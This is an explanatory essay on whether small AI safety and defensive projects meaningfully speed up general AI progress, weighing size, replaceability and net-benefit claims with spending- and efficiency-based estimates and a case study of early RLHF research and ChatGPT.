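# Would It Have Happened Anyway? Replaceability and Timing in the "Drop in the Bucket" Argument for Small AI Projects

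## What does the "drop in the bucket" argument claim?

The "drop in the bucket" argument defends small artificial intelligence (AI) projects against the concern that they help AI in general to advance. Many of these projects aim to make AI safer or to protect people from its misuse. Their founders and funders argue that whatever they add to the abilities of AI systems is negligible compared with the spending of the largest companies, and that somebody else would have added it soon anyway.

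A small project here means a team whose budget is a tiny fraction of a frontier laboratory's. Frontier laboratories are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Small teams get their money from charities and investors with a particular interest in risk. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) describes a grant programme that funds work including automated research tools and computer security, because the institute expects very capable AI to arrive soon. On the commercial side, Clifford's *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) invited founders to join a small London cohort for "defensive acceleration", which means building technology that protects people against the biggest threats.

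### How a defensive project can speed up AI

Suppose a team with a budget of $5 million a year builds a tool that repairs flaws in software before attackers can use them. To get a good model on that budget, the team develops a better training method and publishes it. The method has an efficiency gain of 2%, which means that anyone who uses it needs about 2% less computation to train a model to the same result. Nothing about the method is specific to repairing software, so a frontier laboratory can use it in its next general model, which may be able to write attack code as well as repair software. The method is the team's capability by-product, which is what a project built for another purpose adds to what AI systems in general can do.

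Some safety projects have expected to produce such by-products. Conjecture, a London start-up for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), announced in April 2022 that it would keep its results private by default. It thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on alignment would turn up ideas that increase capabilities. It reasoned that current models are less useful than they could be partly because they don't do what people want, so even a partial fix could remove a bottleneck. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a similar worry about projects that build AI to help with safety research. Safety research and ordinary AI research may be held back by many of the same weaknesses in AI, such as poor conceptual reasoning and unreliability on tasks with no answer key, so a project that fixes them for safety researchers probably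 fixes them for other AI researchers too.

People who worry about earlier AI progress think that very capable AI could be catastrophic unless other work is finished first, such as developing methods for controlling the systems, passing laws, and repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Much of this work takes calendar time, and there is less time for it if the capability comes sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) point out in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that people differ on how seriously to take this concern. Someone who thinks that faster AI progress is harmless or good doesn't need the drop-in-the-bucket argument, because they see no harm to play down.

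### The argument as its users put it

EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to build and give away a large language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, the group defended the plan by arguing that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. EleutherAI also argued that well-funded organisations would build one whether or not EleutherAI did. It cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over replications was about six months at best, and listed six comparable projects elsewhere. It also judged the release good on balance, because researchers without much money need access to a large model to do safety research on it.

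EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of. Its version of the argument therefore covers groups that follow the frontier, not a group that goes first. The weakest step in its reasoning is the claim that if volunteers with donated computers can build a model like EleutherAI's, "then just about anyone can." Volunteers who manage this in their free time are probably unusual, so their success is weak evidence about what others would have done, or when.

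Ought, a small non-profit laboratory, gave a more cautious answer about Elicit, its AI research assistant. Ought had ten people in August 2022 and reported early on that Elicit had about 1,500 users a month. A reader asked whether the tool might speed up research on AI capabilities more than research on safety. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought replied that he expected the overall risk to humanity to fall, even if Elicit made a "non-zero contribution to ML [machine learning] capabilities". He added that it would be surprising if Elicit helped capabilities a lot compared with organisations explicitly pushing them.

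Stuhlmüller also replied that anyone who fears Elicit will greatly speed up AI research must think it is extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful to safety researchers too. The two effects do grow together, but that doesn't show which is larger. The answer depends on who uses the tool and for what, and Stuhlmüller conceded that Ought was not yet doing very well at supporting safety research in particular.

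Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the general case while defending early work on training models from human feedback. He wrote that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". His reasons were that safety researchers are few, that they aren't trying to accelerate anything, and that adding more people to a field at the same time brings diminishing returns. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes him in order to disagree. Its main objection is that the argument assumes an efficient market in ideas, whereas few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning and, before ChatGPT, they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that looks obvious to one person may not be obvious to the others who are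 supposed to have it next. (Connor Leahy co-founded both Conjecture and EleutherAI, so one person has stood close to both sides of this dispute.)

The most careful version comes from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, who distinguish between two kinds of tool rather than excusing all small projects. The first kind is peripheral to AI progress, such as software that helps people negotiate. They see only two ways these tools could affect the pace of AI. A tool may add to the general excitement and attract investment, or it may draw talented people away from other AI work and slow things down. They expect the net effect to be very small. The second kind could spill over into AI research itself, such as tools that automate research in a neighbouring field. For these, they weigh any harmful effect on timing against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

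The hypothetical repair team's tool might count as peripheral, but its training method clearly doesn't. An argument that excuses the tool therefore doesn't excuse the method.

A by-product can also be hard to see in a list of publications. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* alleges that EleutherAI accelerated capabilities by helping to create Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's online community. Conjecture, the main target of the piece, called it a "hit piece", and the piece doesn't measure the acceleration it alleges. Still, it describes a way of accelerating capabilities that someone who looked only at EleutherAI's models would miss.

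### Three claims that people run together

These statements contain three different claims:

- the size claim, that the project's capability by-product is a small share of all progress in AI;
- the replacement claim, that others would soon have supplied the same thing or something equally good;
- the net-benefit claim, that the project does more good than harm.

EleutherAI made all of these claims within a few paragraphs. Stuhlmüller made the claims about size and net benefit but did not argue that anyone else was about to build Elicit.

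Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as a few changes to the repair team example show. Suppose the training method is worth 2%, which is small compared with a year's progress, but it comes from an area of mathematics that nobody else will look at for a decade. Suppose also that nobody ever uses the repair tool. Then the size claim is true, but the replacement claim is false. The net-benefit claim is also false, because the tool does no good that could outweigh even a slight harm.

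Now suppose the method cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth, three laboratories are weeks away from publishing it themselves, and the tool helps attackers find flaws more than it helps defenders fix them. Then only the replacement claim is true. Suppose instead that the method saves just as much computation, but no other group is close to publishing it, and the tool stops a series of attacks on hospitals and power grids. Then the contribution is large and nobody would soon have replaced it. The project has still done more good than harm if those attacks would have done more damage than the lost preparation time does.

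The claims also need different evidence. Checking the size claim requires knowing how much the method improves models and how fast models are improving without it. The replacement claim depends on who else was working on the problem and how close they were to solving it. The net-benefit claim requires judging how valuable the tool is and how bad it is to lose time, and the size of OpenAI's budget doesn't establish either.

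A commenter on the forum copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* made a similar distinction. The commenter wrote that the observation that others will do the same work shortly afterwards is an argument that the harm is small, and that nobody could reasonably use it to recommend work on capabilities for its own sake. This seems right. If the repair team had built no tool and published only its training method, it could make the size claim and the replacement claim just as well, but it would have no basis for the third claim.

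A small budget doesn't establish even the size claim. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that laboratories with less computing power often produce notable ideas. Its examples are two methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computation needed to train a model by trial and error. Scarcity pushes such companies to try risky ideas that save computation. But Epoch AI also notes that testing whether an idea still works at large scale often takes a lot of computing power, and the rich laboratories have more of it. DeepSeek is also far bigger than a team with $5 million a year. The example supports only the point that a project's share of spending can be a poor guide to its share of progress.

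### Lead time and acceleration

Judging a project's effect requires a counterfactual comparison between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without the project. Replaceability is the degree to which others would have supplied the same output if the project had not existed. The term is familiar from career advice, where advisers asked people to consider what the next-best applicant would have achieved in the same job.

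Lead time and acceleration are easy to confuse. Lead time is how much later the same output, or an equally good substitute, would have appeared without the project. Acceleration is how much earlier AI reaches a given level of capability because of the project. If another group would have published the repair team's method a year later, the lead time is one year. But during that year the method saves laboratories only 2% of their computation. That brings their next model forward by much less than a year, so the acceleration is much shorter than the lead time.

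EleutherAI's six months was a lead time, the head start that OpenAI thought it had over anyone who copied GPT-3. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates speed-ups instead, though for single models rather than for AI as a whole. It estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished its large model GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, with a 90% interval of one to six months. Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner, with an interval of one to six weeks. Meta's speed-up is smaller because its staff was larger and more experienced. Because GPT-3 already existed, neither speed-up would by itself have changed when somebody first reached that level of capability, but outsiders could have downloaded a similar model sooner.

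That last distinction is a problem for EleutherAI's own case. A large language model held by a rich company was replaceable, as the group's list of examples showed. But a model that anyone could download was a different output, and EleutherAI wanted to release one because researchers without money couldn't get such access elsewhere. If others were about to give away an equally good model, the benefit to those researchers was small. If nobody was, the replacement claim fails for the open model, for careless users as well as careful ones.

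The same test applies to defensive tools. If a software company had been about to sell an equally good repair tool, the invented team would have achieved little by building one. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that markets will supply many valuable applications soon after they become feasible. Extra effort may speed up the most obviously profitable ones by "only a few months or weeks", but it may speed up tools with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. Forethought argues that even small speed-ups can matter a great deal, because they may determine whether a defence arrives before the danger it is meant for.

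A team that relies on this reasoning can't also dismiss a few weeks of general AI acceleration as too short to matter. It can consistently argue that its tool brings one defence forward by months while its published method brings AI as a whole forward by far less. This may well be true of many small projects, but the argument depends on estimates of both durations.

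## How is a small contribution turned into days or weeks of acceleration?

There are two simple ways to convert a small project's by-product into a length of time. The spending method compares the project's budget with what everyone else spends on AI. The efficiency method estimates how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same improvement. For the repair team, which spends $5 million a year and found a training method that gives a 2% improvement, the spending method gives between four minutes and an hour, while the efficiency method gives nearly three days. Neither figure allows for the chance that someone else would have found the training method anyway, so both need a correction for lead time.

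### The spending method

A year of AI progress comes out of a year of everybody's effort. If the repair team supplies some fraction of the effort, the simplest assumption is that it also supplies that fraction of the progress:

acceleration = (project's spending / total spending) × 1 year

The answer depends on which spending total the contribution is divided by. The most impressive total is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the firms' forecasts for 2026 as of the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. These add up to $720–740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). As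 a share of $730 billion, the middle of that range, $5 million is equivalent to 3.6 minutes of a year's progress.

This total is much too large. Running a data centre to serve users doesn't advance AI as research experiments do, and the four firms also rent computers to customers who have nothing to do with frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, including the computers that serve ChatGPT's users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. But capital spending leaves out researchers' pay, which is among the costs most similar to those of a project like the repair team's.

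A better total would cover only research, but the public figures are patchy. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on everything it does, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a later report on the company's cash burn, but that is money going out minus money coming in, so it isn't a research budget either.

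Anthropic's figures are more useful because they separate research from serving customers. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on computation for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. By 2026, the balance had shifted further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, at most 27% of it on serving customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the same six months at $9.74 billion.

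At that rate, Anthropic alone spends about $19.5 billion a year on research and development. An estimate of $50 billion for all the frontier laboratories is therefore the right order of magnitude but probably too low for 2026, since it leaves only about $30 billion for OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and everyone else. The repair team's budget is worth 53 minutes if the total is $50 billion and 26 minutes if it is $100 billion. The 3.6-minute figure is therefore too small, but correcting the total raises it only to about an hour.

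The team's spending can also be compared with a narrower total. Suppose that all the groups working on the same sub-problem as the repair team, say a particular way of choosing training data, spend $50 million a year between them. The team then accounts for a tenth of that effort, or 36 days out of the year. These are days of progress on choosing training data, which is only one part of AI. To convert them into progress in AI as a whole, one has to multiply by the sub-problem's share of all progress. The sub-problem takes 0.1% of the $50 billion. If it also yields 0.1% of the progress, the answer is 53 minutes again. If it yields 1%, the answer is nearly nine hours. So a narrower total only changes the result when there is some reason to think that the sub-problem matters more than its budget suggests.

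### What should count as the project's contribution?

The repair team spends most of its $5 million on a tool for repairing software and only some on the training method, so counting the whole budget probably overstates the team's contribution to general AI.

One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* guessed that safety researchers who ignore by-products speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. If the same discount applies to the repair team, 53 minutes becomes about five.

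The guess was part of a calculation for the whole field. Existential safety researchers might make up 1–10% of all AI researchers. Multiplying by the 10% discount puts their share of the field's total acceleration at 0.1–1%. The commenter then assumed that losing a month of preparation does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good, which makes the harm 1–10% of the value of the safety work.

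Further corrections lowered the commenter's own estimate to about 1%. One was that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer, with the rest coming from things like better hardware, experience with products and people learning the trade. By that reasoning, the repair team's 53 minutes should shrink to at most 16 minutes before any discount for the team's purpose.

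The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about the 10%. Other people in AI safety seem to put it closer to 100%, and they may put the alignment work they think is good at ten times the effect of ordinary capabilities work. A factor of ten would turn the repair team's 53 minutes into about nine hours. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements for any of these values. I don't think a general figure can settle the matter for a particular project, because a team that publishes a new training method is very different from one that only studies existing models.

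### Diminishing returns to parallel effort

Dividing one budget by another gives every dollar the same weight, but ten teams working on the same question at once don't answer it ten times as fast. They repeat one another's experiments, they all start with the most promising ideas, and some steps have to wait for others whatever the budget. Economists often model this by treating the pace of research as proportional to spending raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, doubling everyone's spending raises the pace by only 41%, and a small addition to spending speeds research up by half as much as the simple division suggests, so the repair team's 53 minutes would become 26.

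This correction fits a team that joins a crowded field. The commenter who offered the 10% guess also argued that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would lose much more than if they cut their output by 30%, perhaps two to four times as much, partly because they would get in one another's way on the remaining topics. By the same reasoning, a team working where few others work loses less to crowding. A defensive project may be in this position, because its unusual purpose can lead it to problems that frontier laboratories have neglected. Its contribution could then be larger than its share of spending.

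### The efficiency method

The efficiency method uses effective compute instead of the budget. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A laboratory can double it by buying twice as many chips or by finding a way to get the same result with half the computation.

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows r-fold every year, and that a new idea multiplies it by g at a stroke. The acceleration is the time t that ordinary growth would have needed to produce the same gain. That means solving rᵗ = g, which gives

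t = ln g / ln r years

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the repair team's method, g is 1.02. If r is 15, effective compute grows by about 0.74% a day, so a gain of 2% is worth 2.7 days. An idea that doubled effective compute would be worth about 93 days.

An r of 15 roughly corresponds to computation growing fivefold a year and methods becoming three times as efficient. Recent figures from Anthropic fit the growth in computation. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's computing bill for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later, a factor of 4.9. For efficiency, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Its 95% interval of five to fourteen months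 corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

One company's bill may not represent the field, especially as Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period. A slower alternative is the growth in the four big firms' capital spending, which Fitzgerald puts at 84% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Value of a 2% gain | Value of a doubling |
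|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84-fold (four firms' capital spending) | 2.8-fold | 5.2 | 4.4 days | 153 days |
| 4.9-fold (Anthropic's research computing bill) | 1.8-fold | 9 | 3.3 days | 115 days |
| 4.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 14 | 2.7 days | 96 days |
| 4.9-fold | 5.3-fold | 26 | 2.2 days | 78 days |

Spending is a stand-in for computation. If a dollar bought more computation in 2026 than in 2025, computation grew faster than spending did, and the gains are worth slightly less time. But the result isn't very sensitive to this, because it depends on the logarithm of r. Between the first row and the last, r rises fivefold but the value of the team's method only halves. The table also shows that a given improvement is worth fewer days when the field is already moving faster.

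The size of the gain is less certain than the growth rate. The calculation is right only if frontier laboratories adopt the method, if it still works on models far larger than the repair team could afford to train, and if it adds to the tricks those laboratories already use. If the laboratories already have a private method that captures half of the same saving, the team's gain falls to 1% and its value to 1.3 days. If their method captures all of the saving, the team has contributed nothing to the frontier, however good its published results are.

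### Why the two methods disagree

With r at 15, the efficiency method gives an answer 73 times as large as the 53 minutes from research spending, and about a thousand times as large as the 3.6 minutes from capital spending. Its answer is larger because the example assumes that the repair team found a gain of 2%. At the average rate, $5 million of research spending buys 0.01% of a year's progress, which raises effective compute by only about 0.027%. The example therefore assumes a team 73 times as productive per dollar as average research spending.

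Such a team is possible. Much of a frontier laboratory's research budget pays for computation, and a large training run may mostly apply known methods at a greater scale. An idea is also easy to copy. If the team's method saved 2% of what Anthropic spends on computation for training, research and internal use, it would save the company nearly $240 million a year at its early 2026 rate of spending. That is almost fifty times the team's budget, and other laboratories could use the method too.

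But most attempts to find a better training method fail, and people tend to do this calculation for the ones that worked. Suppose that one in fifty teams like this finds a 2% gain and the rest find nothing. The average acceleration per team is then 77 minutes, which is close to the estimate from research spending. A funder deciding whether to support a new project doesn't know what it will find, so they can reasonably start from the spending method. For a team that already has a 2% gain and is deciding whether to publish it, the relevant figure is nearly three days, because the team knows it isn't an average case.

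### Adding lead time

The calculations so far compare the real world with one in which nobody else ever finds the method. This is usually unrealistic, because a saving worth hundreds of millions of dollars gives the laboratories a good reason to look for the method themselves.

With a lead time of one year, any milestone the laboratories reach during that year comes 2.7 days early. At the end of the year, another group supplies the method in the world without the repair team, and that world catches up. If nothing during the year made later research faster, a milestone five years away arrives on the same day in both worlds.

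The lead time also limits the effect on near milestones. An idea that cut the computation needed for training to a tenth would be worth 310 days by the efficiency method. But if three laboratories were only three weeks from publishing the same idea, publishing it first couldn't bring any milestone forward by more than three weeks, again assuming nothing else changed in the meantime.

Even for distant milestones, the acceleration probably isn't zero. The group that would have found the method a year later can now work on something else. If finding it would have cost that group $5 million, the field has gained $5 million of research effort, which equals 53 minutes of acceleration under the spending method. So the repair team might bring milestones in the first year forward by 2.7 days and later ones by less than an hour. If the other group doesn't hear of the publication and does the work anyway,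 the 53-minute gain disappears.

At the other extreme, if no laboratory could take the next step in AI without the team's method, a year's delay in finding it would delay every later milestone by a year. This is hard to believe of a 2% saving, because a laboratory without the method can buy 2% more computation, but it is more plausible for an idea that makes a new kind of system possible.

Most contributions are somewhere between these extremes. If having the method early makes other research a fraction f faster throughout the lead time L, distant milestones come about f × L sooner. Suppose that the 2% saving lets laboratories run more experiments, and that this speeds up their research by 0.4%. Distant milestones then come 1.5 days sooner if the lead time is one year, and about two weeks sooner if it is ten years. A contribution can also speed up other research by attracting investment.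 People who think that ChatGPT sped up AI a great deal usually point to the investment that followed it.

So even if the replacement claim is right and others would have found the same thing a year later, we can't conclude that the acceleration was negligible without knowing how much other work used the finding during that year.

### Do small early steps compound?

All of these estimates would be too low if Conjecture's argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is right. Conjecture argues that progress often looks exponential until a research direction runs out, so moving the curve up "even a little, early on" can have large consequences later. A graph shows two exponential curves, and the one that starts slightly higher reaches the level of dangerous AI much earlier.

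Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that the increase in the graph wasn't small, because it brought the danger forward by a third to a half of the time remaining. That made it equal to everything the rest of the field would achieve in that time. He thought a contribution would need to be something like a training method that reached GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computation to have so large an effect. Another commenter noticed that when the upper curve reached the danger level, it was about twice as high as the lower one. If both curves had the same doubling time, the "small" step was a full doubling of progress.

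Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and gave an example with money. If a discovery now brings $2 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, and this grows by 20% a year, the extra amount after ten years is much more than $2 billion. It is indeed $12.4 billion by then, but the rest of the investment has grown too. If the field started with $100 billion, it would have reached $619 billion without the discovery, so the extra money is still 2% of the total, as it was at the start. At 20% growth, a 2% lead puts the field 40 days ahead in both the first year and the tenth, even though the gap in dollars has grown.

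Shah modeled this with the equation dC/dt = kC, where C is the level of capability and k is a constant, so the rate of progress is proportional to the level already reached. He argued that with this model "there is nothing to be gained by thinking about compounding". One only has to estimate the acceleration directly, as the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same amount of progress.

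The result doesn't depend on growth being exponential. Suppose that the rate of progress is any function f of the current level, so that dC/dt = f(C). The time needed to get from a starting level A to a dangerous level Z is

T(A to Z) = ∫ dC / f(C), taken from A to Z

A contribution that lifts the field from A to an intermediate level B removes the part of the integral from A to B. The part from B to Z is unchanged, because the field moves at speed f(C) at each level regardless of how it got there. So the contribution saves exactly the time the field would have needed to get from A to B. This holds for Conjecture's example of a curve that flattens when a research direction runs out. It also holds for AI systems that help build better AI systems, as long as the amount of help depends only on their capability.

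One participant in the exchange suggested that early steps might have larger effects if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as capability rises. If dC/dt = C², with time in years, a 2% gain at level 1 saves 7.2 days, while the same percentage gain at level 10 saves 0.7 days because the field is moving much faster by then. An early contribution of a given percentage can therefore save more time than a late one, but the time saved doesn't compound. The gain at level 1 brings the dangerous level forward by the same 7.2 days.

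Shah's reply fails when a contribution permanently changes the speed at each level. If someone makes all progress 0.1% faster for good, a milestone five years away arrives about 1.8 days sooner, and one twenty years away arrives about a week sooner. The time saved keeps growing, and starting earlier makes it larger. A lasting increase in the number of researchers, relative to what it would have been, might have this effect, and so might a tool that makes every researcher slightly faster.

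"For good" is a strong condition, though. If another group would have supplied the same tool a year later, the first team is responsible for only that year of faster progress, and 0.1% of a year is about nine hours. The repair team's training method doesn't obviously meet the condition, because it cuts the cost of training once and doesn't make the next improvement easier to find. Conjecture's general claim about small early steps is therefore weak, but a narrower version still holds for contributions that speed up research itself and that nobody else would have made.

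### The overhang correction

The rate of progress may also depend on things that a new idea doesn't speed up. Building a chip factory takes years, and so does training a researcher. If the ideas arrive early and these other inputs don't, progress can be faster for a while but then stalls until the inputs arrive.

Paul Christiano used this to argue that slower progress later partly offsets acceleration now. His argument concerns an overhang, which is capability that existing models and hardware would allow but that nobody has yet drawn out. Drawing it out now makes AI look better now but leaves less to draw out later. He thought it "very plausible" that making AI look better by one year today would shorten the whole path to advanced AI by only half a year. He reasoned that progress also depends on investors gradually raising their spending, hardware improving, people training in the field,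 other kinds of AI research, and companies building products. Better AI speeds all of these up, but by less than a year, because each takes time in its own right.

Christiano's guess would reduce the repair team's 2.7 days to about 1.3 days for a distant milestone, if nobody else were going to find the method. He gave no derivation for the factor of one half. He still thought faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, but less harmful than people would guess if they ignored this effect.

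Another participant described the two ends of the range. At one end, a button makes half of the remaining research happen at once, and research then halts until the calendar has caught up. Pressing it doesn't change the date of advanced AI. At the other end, drawing out an overhang is the only step left before advanced AI, so doing it early brings the date forward by the same amount of time. The participant thought the first case requires near certainty about two things that are hard to be sure of: that somebody would have drawn out the overhang anyway, and that the early progress doesn't attract money or lead to new ideas.

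Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this gap "drastically slowed down progress". A commenter doubted both the origin and the effect, arguing that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay made almost no difference to timelines, except perhaps by delaying investment. Conjecture replied that many groups started training models on such reasoning once it was public, and that the more impressive results drew in attention and money. If the commenter is right, finding the technique a few years early hardly accelerated progress.

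Unpublished work at AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological progress, provides some weak evidence against Christiano's correction. A researcher there described the work, which compared two simple models. In one, an underlying trend depends only on the date, so a big advance now is little help in predicting where the technology will be in ten years. In the other, advances arrive at random and add up, so a big advance brings later milestones closer. In the group's data from AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If early progress were usually offset by slower progress later, growth should have slowed after a large advance. The researcher stressed that the dataset was small and that the group had done no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also roughly exponential, so they may not be a good guide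 to a field that is running out of ideas or hardware.

Applying both the overhang correction and a lead time can discount the same effect twice. If another group would have published the repair team's method a year later, and nothing fed back into further progress in the meantime, the lead time already removes nearly all of the effect on distant milestones and leaves little for the correction to halve. Christiano's halving matters most when the lead time is long, because the field then keeps the benefit of the method for years, and the acceleration depends on how far hardware, investment and people can keep up with it.

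## How much did early research on learning from human feedback speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. A small team at OpenAI developed it for language models, largely out of concern for safety, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF is the best-documented case of people trying to estimate how much a safety project sped up AI. The estimates range from a few days to 16 weeks, partly because people were estimating different things.

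A language model starts by learning to predict text from the internet. At that stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because it only continues the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Through trial and error, the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.

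### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano led much of the early work and told its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). The simplest alignment plan he could see was to have people evaluate what a model does and train the model to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of an action are hard to judge, and he wanted to work on remedies. But most researchers he talked to took little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work.

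Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered simulating the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people, and the first project went surprisingly well. A trial with language models that summer did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, started a larger team on language models in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into products, which resulted in InstructGPT, a set of models that follow instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

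ChatGPT came from a team under John Schulman, who described its origin to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024). Schulman had worked on a system that answered questions using web searches, and concluded that the next version should hold a conversation because people always want to ask follow-up questions. The team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. When GPT-4 finished training in August, its first tuned versions were so good that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The team then combined its chat data with the instruction-following data, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

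### Christiano's few days

Christiano published his defence two months later. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because imitation worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. RLHF would matter more over time, but it would also become more certain that somebody else would have developed it. If he is right, the method never has much chance to accelerate AI, because having it early makes little difference until it is valuable, and by then others have good reason to develop it.

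This leaves out development time. If others start developing the method only when it becomes valuable, they will be late by however long the work takes, and that delay may have begun to matter with ChatGPT.

Long after publishing the piece, Christiano added a footnote with numbers that he called wild guesses. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who were accelerating AI the most, but not among the top 10. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. That is a little more than the 2.7 days the hypothetical repair team gained with its training method.

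The footnote covers one person's work, so it is not an estimate for RLHF. It leaves out the contributions of Irving, Lowe and their colleagues, and it includes work on language models that had little to do with human feedback. Christiano thought the language models were the bigger worry. In his view, the main argument that the team did harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train such models at all. Irving's project required a lot of infrastructure for large language models, which the team built while OpenAI was also developing GPT-2.

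### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He replied that ChatGPT should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else was about to do the same, since Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF in what he counted as the year and a half since GPT-3 came out. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

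Christiano disagreed about the cause. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead. GPT-3.5 was already much more capable than GPT-3 before anyone tuned it for chat. ChatGPT was easy to try, and it was the first of these models that OpenAI had built to talk directly to ordinary users.

He also objected to counting the $10 billion as money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. People had underestimated language models and were going to realize it soon, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

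Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. This was a much broader definition of AI investment than Christiano had assumed. Adding $10 billion to that total would raise it by 2–5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that.

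Christiano estimated that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. The spending method from the previous section gives a similar estimate of 7 to 18 days for one year, or about half that after correcting for diminishing returns. Overall, he guessed that general AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

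Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to two. Much of the gap comes from a multiplier. Habryka counted each dollar of the ChatGPT money three to five times because he expected a good part of it to go directly into the pursuit of general AI, whereas much other AI investment goes into applications. Applied to Christiano's estimate, the multiplier alone gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies.

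Neither of them had data for the multiplier. It seems reasonable for money that Google moved into training language models to compete with OpenAI, but too high for money invested after ChatGPT in start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, with $2 of capital for every $1 of salaries, and paid each employee $300,000, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total staff of 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. But a lower total doesn't by itself make ChatGPT less important. If start-ups still received $100 billion, $10 billion would be nearly 7% of the total instead of 2–5%. The effect would be smaller only if the $10 billion was also too high.

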